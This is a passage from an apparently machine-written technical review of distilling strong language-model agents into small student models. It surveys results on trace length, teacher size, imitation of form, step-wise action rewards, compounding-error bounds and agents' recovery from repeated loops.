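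Cloning then raises the probability of that first thought. The student might learn a fact about one orogeny from a single trajectory, but over a thousand similar ones it is more likely to learn their shared habit of naming the intermediate answer from memory and searching only for what comes next. Asked about an obscure mountain range, the student names a plausible but wrong region, searches for it, and correctly reports the elevation it finds. The search doesn't expose the mistake, because it returns a real article about a real place.

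This student broke the question up correctly. A student with a reasoning gap might have typed the whole question into the search box, or found the region and given its name as the answer.

*Search, Do not Guess* (2026) reports this kind of guessing in real search agents. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, answered questions that require several facts in sequence. Cloning trajectories from Qwen3-32B raised its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, only from 50.6 to 53.2. The paper attributes this to the teacher's reasoning, which often depends on facts in its memory that the student lacks. The paper's Always-Search Policy trains the student to retrieve every essential fact before answering, and it closed much more of the gap with the teacher. The student could evidently follow plans built on searching, so its trouble was with plans that relied on the teacher's memory. Plain cloning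 did no overall harm here, but the student missed most of what it could have learned. A drawback of the Always-Search Policy is that the student will sometimes search for things it already knows.

### Long traces and large teachers

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for a limit on what small models can learn from maths solutions. They fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned students on solutions to problems from the MATH training set and averaged each student's scores on five maths benchmarks.

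Li and colleagues compared long reasoning traces, which try several approaches and backtrack, with short ones. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones. The researchers also compared traces from a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with traces from a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In each comparison, they used only problems that both teachers had solved.

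| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
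| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short traces, and every larger student did better with long ones. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 41.6 percent on MATH with long traces and 52.3 percent with short ones. On GSM8K, it scored 63.8 percent with long traces and 71.7 percent with short ones. The effect of length is fairly solid, since both tests have more than a thousand questions.

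The effect of teacher size is much weaker. It appears only in the three smallest students, and both 3B models did slightly better with the large teacher. Most of the 3.5-point difference for Qwen2.5-0.5B comes from AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. The student solved seven of them after learning from the small teacher and two after learning from the large one. Without that benchmark, the difference is about 1.3 points. Li and colleagues also tried Gemma and Llama teachers. The two students of 1B or less again did better with the smaller teacher, but always by less than two points.

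Li and colleagues conjecture that small students struggle with long traces partly because they know too little of the subject. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which is the same size as Qwen2.5-1.5B but had far more maths training, lost much less from long traces. If they are right, the gap depends less on parameter count.

Mix Distillation, a proposed remedy, combines one part difficult data with four parts easy data. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 after training on a mixture of long and short traces, better than with either kind alone. It averaged 45.8 with a mixture of large-teacher and small-teacher solutions. The student's answers averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long traces, 576 after short ones and 1,249 after the mixture. In one example, the student trained on long traces kept repeating its thoughts and never stopped, and the one trained on short traces gave a wrong answer. The student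 trained on the mixture tried an alternative approach and got the problem right.

### Comparing with the untrained student

Li and colleagues compared trained students only with one another. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the Qwen experiments with the same data and code, and also reported each student's score before training. In most cases, the student scored lower after training.

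Long traces were still worse than short ones for small students, so the result doesn't refute the learnability gap. In practice, though, a developer choosing between these training sets would usually have done better to use neither. The result also raises the possibility that when a student already solves maths problems well, long traces disrupt its existing methods more than short ones do, without being any harder to understand.

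The evidence for Mix Distillation looks weaker when batch size is taken into account. The mixed and ordinary runs both made two passes over the data, but the mixed runs used 20 examples per update instead of two, so they made a tenth as many updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave ordinary training the same batch size, large-teacher solutions alone did at least as well as the mixture. Fewer updates also meant less damage, consistent with the earlier evidence that gentler training preserves more ability. However, they tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and the mixture of teacher sizes, so mixing long and short traces might still help the 3B students.

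They then looked for tasks where small students had more to gain, and chose 15 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as following objects through a series of swaps or closing a sequence of brackets. The teachers beat the students on these tasks by more than 30 points on average. They trained the students on every example that a given teacher had solved. The table averages the results over the 15 tasks. The untrained scores cover all the questions, and the others cover the 40 percent held back for testing.

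| Student | Untrained | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Training helped a great deal here, and long traces did no harm on average, even to the 0.5B student. That student did 4.4 points better with the smaller teacher, while the other students did about two points better with the larger one.

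Kajitsuka and colleagues also examined each task for signs of a capacity gap, where the weaker teacher works better for the smallest students but loses that advantage as students grow. For teacher size, they found this pattern in eight of the eleven tasks where training consistently helped. For trace length, they found it in two of ten. They conclude that the gap exists but does not consistently dominate. That seems right for trace length, but it seems to understate the effect of teacher size. The individual results are noisy, since each task had about 100 test questions and most results come from one run. They repeated four tasks with three random seeds, but none of those was among the eight, so we don't know whether those eight results would hold up.

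A stronger teacher can also help by solving more of the training problems. On the bracket task, the 72B teacher solved 90 of the 150 training examples and the 14B teacher solved 49. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 49 percent after learning from the larger teacher and 14 percent after learning from the smaller one. When Kajitsuka and colleagues restricted both sets to the 44 examples that both teachers solved, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 12 percent with either teacher. Li and colleagues' filter therefore isolates the quality of the traces, but removes an advantage that a developer would normally get. The same probably applies to agents, because a teacher that completes more tasks leaves more trajectories after filtering.

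Training gave worse results where the student was already competent. On a counting task just below the 30-point threshold, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82 percent before training and between 40 and 56 percent afterwards, depending on the teacher. All four teachers scored about 90 percent or more. A developer can check for this risk before training by giving teacher and student a few worked examples and comparing their scores. If the student is already close to the teacher, imitation can add little and may make it worse.

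The learnability gap remains a standard idea in the field, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a known phenomenon. Some researchers have tried to close the gap by adapting the teacher. According to *TeacherGRPO* (2026), training the teacher to resemble the student quickly ruins the teacher's reasoning. The paper instead proposes using rewards to remove redundant steps from the teacher's solutions while keeping those a student needs.

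### Why the smallest students fail with long traces

The most recent evidence on length comes from students with no more than a billion parameters. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) made teachers by blending the weights of two models, one that reasons at length and one that answers briefly. They used three pairs of models, with six blends of each, and tested three students on maths. For each pair, they trained only on problems that all six blends had solved, so the six training sets contained the same problems with different solutions.

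In 41 of the 54 combinations, the student scored lower after training than before. The untrained students averaged 26.9 percent on 200 problems from MATH-500. The average fell to 24.3 percent after they learned from the brief teachers and to 13.9 percent after they learned from the long-reasoning ones.

Much of the loss came from answers that never finished. Students trained on the longest traces wrote an average of 4,820 tokens, compared with 813 before training, and often got stuck repeating themselves. Among the answers they completed, accuracy was usually higher than after training on brief solutions, although the completed problems were also easier. A low score after training on long traces is therefore weak evidence that a student cannot follow the reasoning, since it may follow each step and still fail to finish the solution.

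Kim, Jung and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and found a group of directions in those weights that was tied to hesitation words, a monologue format and long answers. When they removed these directions from the students trained on long traces, accuracy rose from 13.9 to 24.7 percent and the average answer shrank to 1,075 tokens. Cutting answers off at about the same length gave only 16.0 percent, so the students had needed to reason differently as well as stop sooner. None of the changes they tried raised average accuracy above its level before training. For two of the three teacher pairs, students also behaved much as they had before training once the directions were removed, so these directions may contain most of what the teacher had added.

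These students trained on about 1,000 to 2,300 problems, depending on the teacher pair. More data might repair some of the damage, but in earlier work cited by Kim, Jung and colleagues, only larger models recovered fully with more data.

### The form of a plan without its function

A student can copy how a plan looks without learning to use it, and the cloning loss would still reward the written plan. For example, an agent might write a numbered list, record that it is on step three of five, and then ignore the list when choosing its next click.

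Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in chat models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs, and human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data barely covered. The models had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy.

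Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, tested how far form alone can raise maths scores. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no instruction training, on ten worked solutions, which they damaged in different ways.

| Ten training examples | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Worked solutions with right answers | 64.0 |
| Worked solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
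| Worked solutions with the steps shuffled | 52.4 |
| Worked solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

Ten examples cannot teach much mathematics, so most of the improvement must come from ability the model already had. Training on thousands of examples gave no better average than training on ten from each source. Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches the student the expected answer format.

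That conclusion is reasonable for this model, but "format" is a broad term in the study and includes the whole procedure of working step by step. Shuffling the steps lowered the score by almost 12 points, so the student was learning something from their order. Working in steps also helps a model that can do each step, because it provides intermediate results to build on.

The same ten solutions helped some other models much less. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 9.9 to 10.2 percent on a slightly larger set of benchmarks, and a 7B Mistral model went from 3.7 to 3.9 percent. Their instruction-tuned versions scored 37.8 and 15.8 percent, so both models could improve with more training, but ten examples of the format weren't enough.

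Kim, Jung and colleagues provide a clearer case of students showing the outward signs of checking their work with little of the benefit. They took the directions tied to long reasoning and added them, at double strength, to students trained on brief answers. The students began writing hesitation words such as "wait" again, but they completed only 0 to 23 percent of their answers, down from 78 to 96 percent before the change.

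These results all come from maths or chat. An agent's plan may have a different role, since the agent rereads it at every later step and its actions change what it sees. One could test whether an agent uses its plan by altering one line midway through a task and checking whether the next action changes. If it doesn't, the student probably writes plans only because the teacher did.

### Rewarding the action and leaving the thought free

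If a student copies thoughts it cannot use, a developer could stop asking it to copy them. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, train the student to match an expert's actions while it writes its own reasoning. An action can be a step of algebra or a command that a software agent runs. Training works like this:

1. The developer splits an expert solution into steps and turns each step into a separate exercise.
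2. The student reads the task and the expert's earlier steps, then writes its own thoughts and proposes the next action.
3. A text-matching program compares that action with the expert's and gives a reward. The thoughts do not affect the reward, though an answer in the wrong format scores −1.
4. The student makes several attempts at each exercise, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

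The reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the total length of the matching passages and $T$ is the combined length of the two actions. Identical actions score 1. Suppose the expert runs "grep -n skip config.py", which searches a file for the word "skip", and the student searches for "ignore" instead. The commands have 22 and 24 characters and share 19 of them in matching passages, so the reward is 38/46, or about 0.83. That is generous if "ignore" appears nowhere in the file. A different command that finds the right line could score much lower. The reward measures resemblance to the expert's action, and only indirectly whether the action would work.

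This method gives the student useful feedback even on tasks it never completes, because some of its proposed steps will still be closer to the expert's than others. Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers gives no reward when every attempt fails. Deng and colleagues discard exercises on which all the attempts score nearly the same, because the student can learn little from them.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 24.6 percent across four maths benchmarks before training on s1K-1.1, a set of hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Direct fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lowered the average to 16.6, while reinforcement learning on final answers alone gave 24.5. Supervised Reinforcement Learning raised it to 27.6, or 28.3 when followed by reinforcement learning on final answers. Rewarding similarity to the complete solution, without dividing it into steps, gave 25.9. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct,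 the two methods in sequence raised the average from 16.4 to 19.5, with most of the gain on the easier benchmarks.

Direct fine-tuning on this data doesn't always do damage. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, trained the same model on full DeepSeek-R1 traces from the same dataset, and its average on their maths benchmarks rose from 31.8 to 36.0. They trained only a small set of added weights and made three passes over the data, whereas Deng and colleagues allowed up to 30 passes and chose the best version on a validation set. The studies shared only two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and 2025, on which scores changed by at most one problem out of 30 in either study when the model gave one answer per problem.

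Liu and colleagues did better still by using only part of each trace. The student searches for the shortest opening of the teacher's trace that it judges sufficient to solve the problem, then writes the rest itself. If the answer is right, they train the student on the teacher's opening followed by its own continuation. This raised the average to 39.6. The student gets more help where it judges that it needs it, although it may misjudge what it can finish.

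Deng and colleagues also tested their method on software repair, which is closer to the work of an agent. They split 5,000 successful trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 steps and rewarded Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for proposing similar commands. They evaluated the models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. When given the files that needed changing, the trained model fixed 14.8 percent of the issues, the untrained model 5.8 percent, and SWE-Gym-7B, a version of the same model fine-tuned by imitation, 8.4 percent. When the models also had to find the right files, they fixed 8.6, 3.2 and 4.2 percent respectively.

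This result is encouraging, but SWE-Gym-7B came from an earlier project with different training trajectories, so the teacher's data may account for some of the difference. The test also used a fixed procedure in which the model first finds the files and then writes a patch, so it is weak evidence about planning over dozens of freely chosen actions.

The results show that a student can learn from an expert without copying the expert's thoughts, but they are weaker evidence that copying the thoughts caused the damage. In another maths comparison, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the student on DeepSeek-R1's final written solutions, leaving out the long reasoning before them. The average still fell, to 16.3 percent. These solutions supplied the same steps that Supervised Reinforcement Learning used as its targets, so token-by-token copying seems to have been harmful even without the thoughts.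 The student may also have lost its own habit of thinking first, because these examples contained no thinking. Rewarding both thoughts and actions with the same reinforcement learning method would help separate these explanations.

The method also needs expert solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the student must already be good enough to propose some sensible actions. Because every exercise starts from the expert's earlier steps, the student still gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes.

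## Why small errors grow over a long task

Premise 3 is that successful teacher trajectories rarely contain the situations a student's errors create. The theory comes from robotics. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to a 1989 project on a self-driving vehicle. Researchers who train language-model agents still rely on this theory. Lyu and colleagues and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* both cite a theorem that a student's total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

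### Situations the agent creates for itself

Before step $t$, an agent reads the task and everything that has happened since:

$$s_t = (x, r_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, r_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $x$, $r$ and $a$ are the task, thoughts and actions as before, and $s_t$ is the agent's situation at step $t$. Covariate shift is the difference between the distribution of $s_t$ that the teacher produces over many tasks and the one the student produces when acting alone. There is no shift at step 1, when both have read only the task.

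*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several sources of the shift. The student may be too small to reproduce the teacher's decisions, the demonstrations may miss some variations of the task, the environment may behave randomly, and the teacher may be inconsistent. Any of these can lead the student into situations the training data barely covers, where it is more likely to choose badly and end up in even less familiar ones.

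An agent's past choices affect its later ones in two ways, by changing the environment and by appearing directly in what the agent reads. Spencer and colleagues illustrate the second with a car that learns to stop at yellow lights. A human driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so the car can predict the driver's action very well by repeating the previous action. This looks like excellent imitation on recordings of the driver, but on the road the car brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking.

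A language-model agent's earlier errors are especially likely to affect its later steps directly, because it rereads all its earlier thoughts. Suppose a coding agent writes that the bug must be in the parser. In a strong teacher's successful trajectories, such a diagnosis is usually right, and the following steps act on it. Imitating these trajectories therefore teaches the student to act on its own diagnoses, even when they are wrong.

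Spencer and colleagues attribute the braking problem to limited data or a limited model, rather than to a confusion of cause and effect, as some researchers do. They argue that the car can see everything that matters to the decision, so cloning would learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a model able to represent the driver. The usual check, measuring the student's error on unused teacher trajectories, doesn't reveal the problem because it still tests the student in the teacher's situations.

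### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the guarantee for plain imitation gets worse with the square of the horizon. Suppose that in the teacher's situations, the student departs from what the teacher would do with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Suppose also that each step costs between 0 and 1, depending on the situation the agent is in. In the form that Lyu and colleagues use, the student's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most

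$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Imagine the student and the teacher attempting the same task with the same luck. Until the student first departs, their attempts are identical and cost the same.
2. Their expected costs at step $t$ can therefore differ by no more than the probability that the student has already departed. There were $t-1$ earlier chances to do so, each with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so this is at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$.
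3. Adding up $(t-1)\varepsilon$ from $t=1$ to $H$ gives $\varepsilon\,(0+1+\cdots+(H-1))$, which is the bound.

The bound grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task gives the student more chances to leave the teacher's path and more steps to take after leaving it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the looser bound $H^2\varepsilon$.

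They also point out that some problems do behave this badly. In one, a program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but has to use its own previous answer when it runs alone. At an error rate of 1 percent, their formula gives an expected 3.9 mistakes over 30 items. The same formula applies to keeping track of whether a running count is odd or even, where one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip cancels it.

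### What recovery is worth

If a student has a 1% chance of departing from the teacher's path at each step of a 30-step task, the bound allows an average of up to 4.35 off-path steps per attempt.

If the departures are independent and no error can be undone, the student is still on the path after $t$ steps with probability $0.99^t$. The expected number of off-path steps is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{29}\left(1-0.99^t\right)\approx 3.97$$

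The bound is therefore close to the truth for this student. Now suppose that after each off-path step the student has a 30 percent chance of getting back. If $p_t$ is the probability of being off the path after $t$ steps, then $p_0=0$ and

$$p_{t+1}=0.7\,p_t+0.01\,(1-p_t)$$

This probability levels off at about 3.2 percent, and the expected number of off-path steps falls to 0.86. The table repeats the calculation for a short task and for an 80-step task, about the length of a long software repair. It also includes a student that never recovers but makes half as many errors.

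| Expected off-path steps | 10-step task | 30-step task | 80-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bound, 1% error rate | 0.45 | 4.35 | 31.6 |
| 1% error rate, no recovery | 0.44 | 3.97 | 24.8 |
| 0.5% error rate, no recovery | 0.22 | 2.08 | 13.9 |
| 1% error rate, 30% chance of recovery per step | 0.22 | 0.86 | 2.48 |

On the 10-step task, halving the student's error rate helps as much as giving it the ability to recover. On the 80-step task, a student that can recover takes less than a fifth as many off-path steps as one that cannot recover but has half the error rate. To match the recovering student at 30 steps, a student that never recovers would need an error rate of about 0.2 percent. Recovery matters more on longer tasks because without it, even a rare error puts the student off the path for all the remaining steps, and a longer task has more of them.

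The difference is also large when only the final outcome counts. If an attempt fails whenever it ends off the path, the 30-step student fails 26 percent of the time without recovery and 3.2 percent with it.

The constant 30 percent chance of escaping an error at each step is a simplification. At that rate, fewer than one error in a thousand would last 20 steps, yet the student in the yamllint transcript was still rereading the same files after 29 turns. One transcript is weak evidence, but some errors may be much harder to escape than others, or agents may become less likely to escape the longer they have been stuck.

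### Whether a mistake can be undone

Recovery also has to be possible. A coding agent that edits the wrong line can revert the edit, but an agent that emails the wrong customer cannot take the message back. Ross and colleagues measure how recoverable mistakes are with a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the teacher takes over right after it. If the teacher needs only a few steps to get back on course, $u$ is small however long the task is, but if a mistake ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps remaining.

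The number $u$ determines how much a developer can gain by training the student in situations that the student itself reaches. The guarantee for this training, of which DAgger is the best-known example, is $uH\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the horizon if $u$ stays small. If $u$ grows with the horizon, the guarantee is no better than the quadratic one.

Some evidence suggests that language-model agents usually make reversible mistakes. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) examines the turns where an untrained student's next-token probabilities differed most from the teacher's. The teacher took over from each of these turns in eight separate attempts, and it could still finish the tasks. So the student had not reached states from which the teacher couldn't recover, although several training methods assume that it does. A small $u$ requires only that the teacher can recover.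 The 30 percent in the example was the student's own chance of recovering, which may be much lower than the teacher's.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers the worst case, because it holds for any environment and any behaviour away from the teacher's path. It does not account for a pretrained language model's earlier training on many error messages and discussions of failed repairs, which may help the model cope with a failing test that never appeared in the teacher's trajectories.

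The bound also counts every departure from the teacher as an error. This is often reasonable in robotics, where there may be one correct steering angle, but rarely in text. A teacher that samples its words would choose different ones on a second attempt, and two different searches can find the same article. If $\varepsilon$ counts every difference in wording, it will be close to 1. For a 30-step task, the bound already exceeds 30 off-path steps once $\varepsilon$ passes 7 percent, so it is no longer informative. Applying the bound sensibly means counting only the departures that put the task at risk, which no formula identifies.

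How much errors compound also depends on how they are spread across attempts. A student that goes wrong at every step on 1 percent of tasks and never on the rest still has a 1 percent error rate at each step. But on a 30-step task it averages only 0.29 off-path steps, because its errors are concentrated in attempts that have already failed. The bound of 4.35 is reached only when no attempt contains more than one error. If a small student's mistakes cluster on tasks that are too hard for it, the bound will greatly overstate how much they compound.

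Lyu and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They use the bound to compare cloning with their own method under standard assumptions, and warn that the result is not an unconditional guarantee for real agents.

### When length stops mattering

A more serious challenge is a theorem that Foster and colleagues proved in 2024. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem and builds on it. The theorem concerns cloning with the logarithmic loss, which developers of language-model agents already use.

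The key observation is that adding up the log-probabilities of all the steps gives the log-probability of the entire trajectory, apart from the environment's contribution, which training cannot change. Although the loss looks like a list of separate predictions, minimising it fits the student to the teacher's distribution over whole attempts. Standard statistical results then show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

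$$D_H^2(P_{\text{student}}, P_{\text{teacher}})\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of trajectories the two models produce when each acts alone. It is 0 when every trajectory is equally likely under both models and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. The right side includes $n$, the number of training trajectories, and $|\Pi|$, the number of different policies the student could learn, but not the horizon.

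This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which takes $\varepsilon$ as given. A longer trajectory contains more steps to learn from, so if the student uses the same weights at every step, as a language model does, the same number of trajectories can reduce the error rate per step as the task gets longer. In the table above, that rate stayed at 1 percent for every length. If the chance of departing at some point in an attempt stayed at 26 percent instead, the error rate per step would be 1 percent for a 30-step task and 0.38 percent for an 80-step one.

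The theorem needs several conditions before length drops out:

- The set of policies the student could learn must include the teacher's.
- Training must find the policy with the lowest loss.
- The trajectories must come from the teacher whose performance the student is supposed to match.
- The total reward must not grow with the number of steps. A task that is simply passed or failed satisfies this.

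How quickly more data helps also depends on how predictable the teacher is. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the student's shortfall in reward for two kinds of teacher. If the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall is at most proportional to the squared distance, so making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many trajectories. If the teacher varies, as a language model does when it samples its words, the bound depends on the distance itself, and the same improvement takes a hundred times as many.

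The theorem describes how error changes with length, but it doesn't guarantee that the error is small. A student with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. If each setting is counted as a separate policy, 2,000 trajectories give an upper bound of about 78 million on a distance that cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative. Better measures of the policy set's size give smaller bounds, but a developer with a few thousand trajectories shouldn't rely on the theorem to show that cloning will work.

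### Students that cannot represent the teacher

The first condition is the doubtful one for a small agent. Rohatgi and colleagues say it may fail when a strong teacher is distilled into a weaker student, and they show that the error can then depend on the horizon $H$ again. In some problems, the student has an available policy whose squared distance from the teacher is at most $d$, but cloning picks a policy whose squared distance grows in proportion to $Hd$ until it reaches a ceiling. If $d$ is 0.001, the squared distance is roughly 0.03 at a horizon of 30, ignoring constants. For text, $H$ counts tokens, and an agent's trajectory can contain many thousands of them.

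The logarithmic loss is partly why errors grow. A student that behaves almost exactly like the teacher but gives zero probability to one sentence in the training data has infinite loss, so training will reject it in favour of a student that is worse nearly everywhere but gives every sentence some probability. In the worst cases that Rohatgi and colleagues construct, cloning learns nothing useful even though a good policy is available. They note that cloning avoids the growth when the teacher is close to some available policy by a stricter measure, one very sensitive to events to which either model gives almost no probability.

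Rohatgi and colleagues can limit the damage to a factor of about $H$ by smoothing the loss and changing how they select the final model. The smoothing requires the teacher's probabilities, which the provider of a closed model may not release. They also prove that no loss that adds up separate terms for each token can do better than a factor proportional to $H$. This limit applies to the losses used when a teacher responds to the student's own attempts, so interactive training doesn't entirely remove the effect of length. A different statistical method avoids the growth in principle, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

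Whether a student can represent its teacher depends on the task as well as the student's size. A model with a billion parameters cannot store all of a large teacher's knowledge of geography, so it cannot reproduce the teacher's habit of naming the intermediate answer from memory. But it might represent the same teacher very well on a narrow job, such as filling in one company's expense forms. A developer can roughly check this by comparing the student's loss with the teacher's on teacher trajectories held out of training. A gap that persists after thorough training on plenty of data suggests that the student cannot represent the teacher.

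Sriraman and colleagues note that training on the student's own output often works better than cloning even when the teacher and student have the same architecture and the student could in principle become an exact copy, so size cannot explain the difference. They suggest that the teacher's mistakes are responsible. In their model, the teacher makes the right choice most of the time but acts on noise with probability $\eta$ at each step, and the student has to match what the teacher would achieve without the noise.

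They prove that the number of trajectories cloning needs then grows exponentially with the horizon, roughly because clean demonstrations become rare. If 5 percent of steps are noisy, 21 percent of 30-step trajectories are free of noise, but only 1.7 percent of 80-step trajectories are. If the student can query the same noisy teacher about the situations it reaches itself, the number of attempts it needs grows no faster than a power of the horizon.

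Their experiments support this. In one, the student adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and the teacher is corrupted 20 percent of the time. In the other, the student solves school maths problems and the teacher samples its words very randomly. Training on the student's own attempts worked far better than cloning when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when it was clean. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary agent distillation, because the success filter removes trajectories in which a slip ruined the attempt, though it keeps those in which the teacher slipped and still succeeded.

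### When the teacher has to be present

Spencer and colleagues define three regimes based on whether the student can represent the teacher and whether the teacher's data covers the student's situations.

| Regime | Can the student represent the teacher? | Does the teacher reach the student's situations? | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Enough demonstrations |
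| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Some of them never | A teacher who responds to the student's attempts |

Spencer and colleagues found that the standard tests of imitation learning were in the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations per task, plain cloning nearly matched the teacher on most of seven simulated control tasks, scoring 5,349 on one walking task against the teacher's 5,496. Some earlier papers had reported that cloning did badly on such tests, but Spencer and colleagues got reasonable results after training more thoroughly or choosing a different kind of model. A cloned agent that performs poorly may likewise have had too little training or used the wrong kind of model.

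In the Goldilocks regime, the student never reaches a situation more than $C$ times as often as the teacher does. The extra cost of cloning is then at most $HCu\varepsilon$ or $H^2\varepsilon$, whichever is smaller. For the 30-step student with $C=5$ and $u=1$, this lowers the bound from 9 to 1.5. A developer can remove the factor $C$ without further input from the teacher by running the student in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then giving more weight to the demonstrations that resemble them.

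In the hard regime, the student reaches situations that appear in no demonstration, so reweighting the demonstrations cannot help. Spencer and colleagues hold that compounding on the order of $H^2\varepsilon$ is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the teacher can respond to those situations.

It is hard to tell which regime a language-model agent is in, because its situation includes the exact text of everything it has written. If a student is only twice as likely as the teacher to write each of the 100 tokens in a particular thought, it is $2^{100}$ times as likely to write the whole thought, which makes $C$ far too large for the bound to be informative. Taken literally, this calculation would put almost every small agent that cannot represent its teacher in the hard regime.

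A student can treat two differently worded histories as the same kind of situation, so the teacher's trajectories don't have to match the student's history exactly, but they do need to include a similar problem. A trajectory in which the teacher reverts a bad patch may help when the student's own patch fails, but it won't help a student that is rereading the same file for the tenth time. Collecting more successful trajectories from the same tasks will mostly add situations the student already handles.

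## Repetition and failed recovery in distilled agents

Recovery matters more as tasks get longer, but the theory of compounding errors doesn't establish whether distilled agents are bad at it. Repetition is the most visible sign that they might be. An agent trained on a stronger model's trajectories may run nearly the same search turn after turn until it reaches its step limit. This is fairly easy to measure, but it is harder to tell whether imitation causes the repetition or just fails to correct it.

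### Measuring recovery

An agent can succeed by avoiding errors as well as by recovering from them, so researchers need measures of recovery other than the success rate. The simplest compares each turn with the agent's earlier turns and treats high similarity as a sign that the agent is stuck. This works in any environment and needs no answer key. But it counts some useful work as repetition. For example, an agent reading a long file fifty lines at a time writes nearly the same command each time. Low similarity doesn't prove recovery either, since the agent may never have gone wrong or may have tried one bad idea after another.

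If an environment has recognisable states, researchers can count how often an agent gets out of a loop. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) reports this for a game in which a model moves between Wikipedia pages by following links. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13 percent of the easy games and recovered in 62 percent of those. In the hardest games, most models almost never recovered, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, recovered 12 percent of the time. Large models get stuck too. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B each looped in 73 percent of the medium games.

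*SciAgentGym* (2026) uses a stricter measure for scientific tool use, the probability that an agent's next action after a mistake is correct. An agent that needs two turns to recover gets no credit. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairer test, which gives every model the same history ending in a mistake and counts how many finish the task.

### Stagnation in cloned students

Cao and colleagues measured repetition in small agents trained by plain cloning. The teacher, GPT-4.1, attempted 3,000 problems from MATH and 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, and the researchers kept its successful trajectories. They trained eight students from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The students act by writing short programs, which can call a search tool, and have at most ten turns.

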